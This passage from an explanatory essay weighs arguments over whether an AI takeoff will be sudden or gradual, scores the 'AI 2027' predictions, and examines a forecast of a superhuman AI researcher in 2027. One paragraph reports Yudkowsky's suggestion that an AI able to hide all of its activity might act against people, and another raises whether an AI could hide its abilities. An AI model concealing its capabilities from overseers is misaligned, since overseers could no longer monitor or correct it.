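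Christiano made the argument testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output currently grows 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years, and doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. AI Impacts looked for times when output had broken a similar pattern and found a likely case between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, though any estimate of output for that period is very rough.

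*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually yet have little effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that the result depends on how fast AI's output grows. If AI can substitute perfectly for people, total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at a constant 1, let AI output start at *a*, and multiply it by *g* each year. Total output then doubles within a year when

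1 + g × a = 2 × (1 + a), so a = 1 ÷ (g − 2)

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 100% of human output | 1.98 times |
| 4 times | 50% | 1.50 times |
| 10 times | 12.5% | 1.13 times |

Ordinary growth in human output would push the figure in the top row past a full doubling, so the takeoff in that row would pass Christiano's test. The takeoffs in the other two rows would fail, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential in every row. Failing the test would therefore show that a takeoff was fast, but not that it was discontinuous.

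Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first but denies that they must matter much. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because testing and approval take far longer. He also suggests that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing would have reason to wait, while one able to hide everything might act. Alexander illustrates the general idea with an AI whose IQ triples every year. An increase from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while an increase from 66 to 200 transforms society.

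Among the historical cases, the atomic bomb fits Yudkowsky's description best, because a bomb below the critical mass does not explode. Translation and driving fit Christiano's, since people used poor online translation for years and Waymo runs a taxi service with cars that still need help about every 200 miles. AI research looks more like translation so far, because AI has been speeding up parts of the work before it can do all of it. These cases don't show whether an AI could hide its abilities, since none of the earlier technologies had a reason to hide theirs.

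### Bottlenecks and slow deployment

People who expect gradual progress, including Google DeepMind, also cite the many separate problems that AI researchers have to solve. Solving many separate problems makes progress smoother when a product is useful without some of its parts, but if every part is essential, bottlenecks can cause a leap. If nine parts of a system improve 100-fold while the tenth prevents overall performance from improving, fixing the tenth releases the whole gain at once. Similarly, years of progress in aircraft speed affected the record for crossing the Atlantic only once aeroplanes had enough range.

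In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different argument for a gradual takeoff. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because mistakes can have serious consequences in fields such as medicine. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign them around it.

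History strongly supports advocates of a gradual takeoff when they say that commercial products spread slowly. Ocean liners still carried most transatlantic passengers well into the 1950s, more than thirty years after the first non-stop flight, and driverless taxis are still spreading city by city. But slow adoption by the public is weak evidence of how fast AI can improve. The US government used the atomic bomb three weeks after first testing it, and an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers immediately. Yudkowsky argues that slow adoption supports the case for a sudden takeoff, because if regulators delay useful but limited systems, those systems will have little time to change the economy before much more powerful ones arrive.

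### Choosing the comparison

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two claims that people often treat as one. "Sudden emergence" means that AI with general, human-level ability appears abruptly, and an "explosive aftermath" means that its abilities then grow extremely quickly. He considers sudden emergence less likely. The ape and missing-insight arguments are mainly about emergence, while the self-improvement argument is mainly about the aftermath.

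*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) discusses the "brain in a box" scenario, in which one human-like AI appears in a world with little other advanced AI. That scenario no longer fits, because any new system will now arrive among many slightly weaker ones, which may already have made some of the easier improvements. Explosive progress could still follow, but it would start from a more advanced world.

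Alexander calls a debate "reference class tennis" when each side keeps answering one analogy with another. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and the evolution of humans, while Christiano prefers chess programs, ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution. The choice of examples largely determines whether an AI takeoff looks likely to be sudden or gradual. Even estimates of how often technologies leap range from roughly 10% to 32%, depending on how researchers chose the technologies.

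People also classify the same case differently. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats powered flight as a discontinuity and attributes this mostly to the small number of people working on it, but aircraft speed records contain no leap until 1956. Comparing mechanisms instead of whole technologies helps, though it still takes judgement. This means asking whether a technology works at all without its last part, how many people are working on it, and how far ahead the first working version starts. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that advanced AI is a special case and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

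### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, with specific dates, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, though any single detail might still be unlikely.

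| Claim in *AI 2027* | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading AI companies are worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October 2025 |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
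| China starts to merge its AI projects under state control | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| China's best AI is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on one index |
| AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Unscored |
| The leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year and a value of $2.5 trillion | 2026 | Unscored |
| AI surpasses the best human programmers | March 2027 | Not yet due |

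BMann Consulting's *AI 2027* quotes two more claims for late 2026: that AI has taken some jobs while creating others, and that the stock market has risen 30% during the year. These claims also have no published score. The jobs claim is so vague that it would be true of almost any labour market.

The authors have graded the earlier claims themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable claims at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power. At 65% of the pace, events that the scenario placed 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027, would take

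21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

and so arrive around the end of 2027. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

These percentages depend on some awkward choices. Progress on AI's speed-up of research scored only 17%, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting speed-up, as one member explained in an exchange at Second Thoughts. The team deserves credit for recording several misses, including on China, but it is still grading its own predictions.

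Other forecasters had a similar outlook in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* They overestimated the SWE-bench score for the end of 2025 (88% predicted, 81% actual) but predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. One would expect the reverse if adoption were always slower than progress in capability. High revenue is still far short of a transformed economy, though.

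FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more cautious estimate to AI 2027, checked the scenario against events a year later. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found unnerving parallels, such as a model that became a strong hacker as a side effect of learning to code. FutureSearch moved its median forecast for superhuman programming from 2032 to 2031.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates have moved much further, in both directions. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's forward by a similar amount. In November Lifland and colleagues forecast that an even more advanced system, a superhuman AI researcher, would probably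 arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that since August these forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The condition is reasonable, but if the predicted events come late, it makes it harder to judge whether the forecast was wrong. American fusion planners similarly tied their dates to budgets in 1976, and nobody tested the faster schedules because the money never came.

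*AI as Normal Technology* makes far fewer dated predictions. It mainly forecasts that AI will transform the economy over decades. This can't be confirmed for many years, but a four-year doubling of world output in the early 2030s would refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Contests and experiments can test both predictions, but the essay sets no deadline or margin, so graders would have to decide how large a lead counts as meaningful.

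The two forecasts could both look right for a while. If an AI company automated its research in 2027 while most hospitals and factories operated as before, *AI 2027* would be right about capability and *AI as Normal Technology* would be right about deployment, but their predictions about what would happen next conflict.

### One claim in five parts

The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is specific enough to examine as a discontinuity claim. Its milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company is likely to test this choice, so scoring the forecast would depend on insiders' opinions.

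The past trend is also indirect because the milestone is a yes-or-no event, so Lifland and colleagues extend several other measures. AI's skill at choosing research directions points to July or September 2027, the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated points to late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own speed-up point to mid-2028. Because much of the evidence comes from recent work at one company, the agreement among these dates is weaker support than it appears.

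The forecast may not involve a leap. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this milestone before 2029, so an arrival in late 2027 would come about a year before his median. But two of those three extrapolations reach it in 2027. The forecast is therefore for fast progress along a trend that recently steepened, which is a change in growth rate.

The date is clear, apart from the condition about a slowdown. Under the 30% allowance that Mullins used for older forecasts, a claim made in November 2026 for the end of 2027 would count as correct if it came true by about May 2028.

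The main reason is METR's study of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The authors' August model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, so they had good reason to revise it. But if AI caused only 44% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli's argument about computing power implies, the speed-up is about 1.4. Much of the revision therefore depends on a guess about AI's share of the acceleration, which outsiders can't check.

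The claim is much better specified than Dostert's forecast of machine translation, and it relies on recent measurements, as AlQuraishi's successful extrapolation for proteins did. But like the carmakers' forecasts, it may rely on measured tasks that leave out the hardest part of the job. A 2027 date is plausible, but calling it "likely" seems too confident when the evidence is about a year of accelerated progress at one company. The forecasters could most easily improve the claim by naming now who will judge it at the end of 2027, and on what evidence.
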